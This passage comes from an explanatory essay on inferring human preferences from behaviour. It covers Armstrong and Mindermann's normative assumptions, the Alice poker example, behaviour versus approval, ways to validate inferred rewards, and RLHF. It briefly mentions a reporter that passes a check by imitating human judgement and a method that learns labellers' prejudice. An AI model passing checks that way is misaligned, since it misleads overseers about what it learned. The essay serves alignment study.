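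The 2024 paper also proves that tiny changes in observed behaviour can correspond to nearly opposite reward functions. In the simplest case, a person who chooses cake 50.1 percent of the time and one who chooses it 49.9 percent of the time behave almost identically, but a Boltzmann-rational model gives them opposite preferences. Because both people hardly care, a mistake about their preferences does little harm by their own standards. The error in the discount factor is more serious because its harm has no such limit.

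### Evidence beyond behaviour

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Two examples are that people are at least roughly rational and that anchoring is a bias.

Ann says she is on a diet, but this is evidence of what she wants only if we assume that she is usually honest about it. Speech is also behaviour, and in the fourth account in the table she says it because she likes people to think she is dieting. That account predicts her words as well as sincerity does.

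*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario that needs very few such assumptions. We label some examples of biases and preferences, and the system learns the categories well enough to use psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want. Those texts then give it far more information than the labels did.

In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate. He thinks anchoring is formally very similar to a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias. A system that learned "bias" from a few cases might then classify new ones badly, and more intelligence wouldn't help. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth.

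How a person reasons could provide information that their behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player called Alice who has a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win the money. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Either goal would lead her to call, but if we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

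That works for a program whose variables are accurately named. A brain has no labels, so we would need further assumptions about how brains represent things to decide which activity represents the cards. Scientists can test some of these assumptions in experiments that control what a person sees.

A more practical source of information is the difference between what people do and what they approve of. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests that if Ann eats cake but disapproves when a machine orders it for her, the difference probably comes from a bias that affects one response more than the other. We would still have to decide which response to trust. People give less weight to the future when they act than when they say what they prefer, which is a reason to trust approval over behavior about diets. But approval has its own biases, such as wanting to make a good impression.

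### Which checks count as validation

A test of an inferred reward function has to use something that the degenerate accounts get wrong. No amount of held-out behaviour is enough, because those accounts predict it correctly.

Tasks with known rewards do qualify, because an experimenter can pay people to play a game, infer their goals from their moves, and check whether the inferred goals match the payments. This tests the inferred planner as well as the reward. But Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task, so a planner learned from a game may not describe Ann at dinner.

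We could also run an ordinary held-out test on human judgements. People would label 100 of Ann's decisions as mistakes or not, and we would fit the method to 80 of them and test it on the other 20. The degenerate pairs would fail immediately, because Ann never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs and always does under the anti-greedy pair.

However, it measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels. If they share a prejudice about dieting, the method will pass by learning that prejudice, just as the reporter that imitates human judgement passes in the diamond example. Comparing labels from different cultures, or from Ann at different times, would show how much the answer depends on who is asked and when. Agreement among labels, approval and known-reward tasks would be stronger evidence than any of them alone, because a false account would have to fit all three.

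Many developers now ask people for feedback instead of watching what they do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* gives the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as one reason. Typically, people compare two examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns a reward function from their choices.

But that also requires an assumption about how people get from what they want to the choice they report. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested with human participants whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way the learning method assumes. If they can, the assumed planner would become more accurate without anyone having to discover people's natural one. The preferences people express this way might still not be the ones they would want a machine to act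 on.
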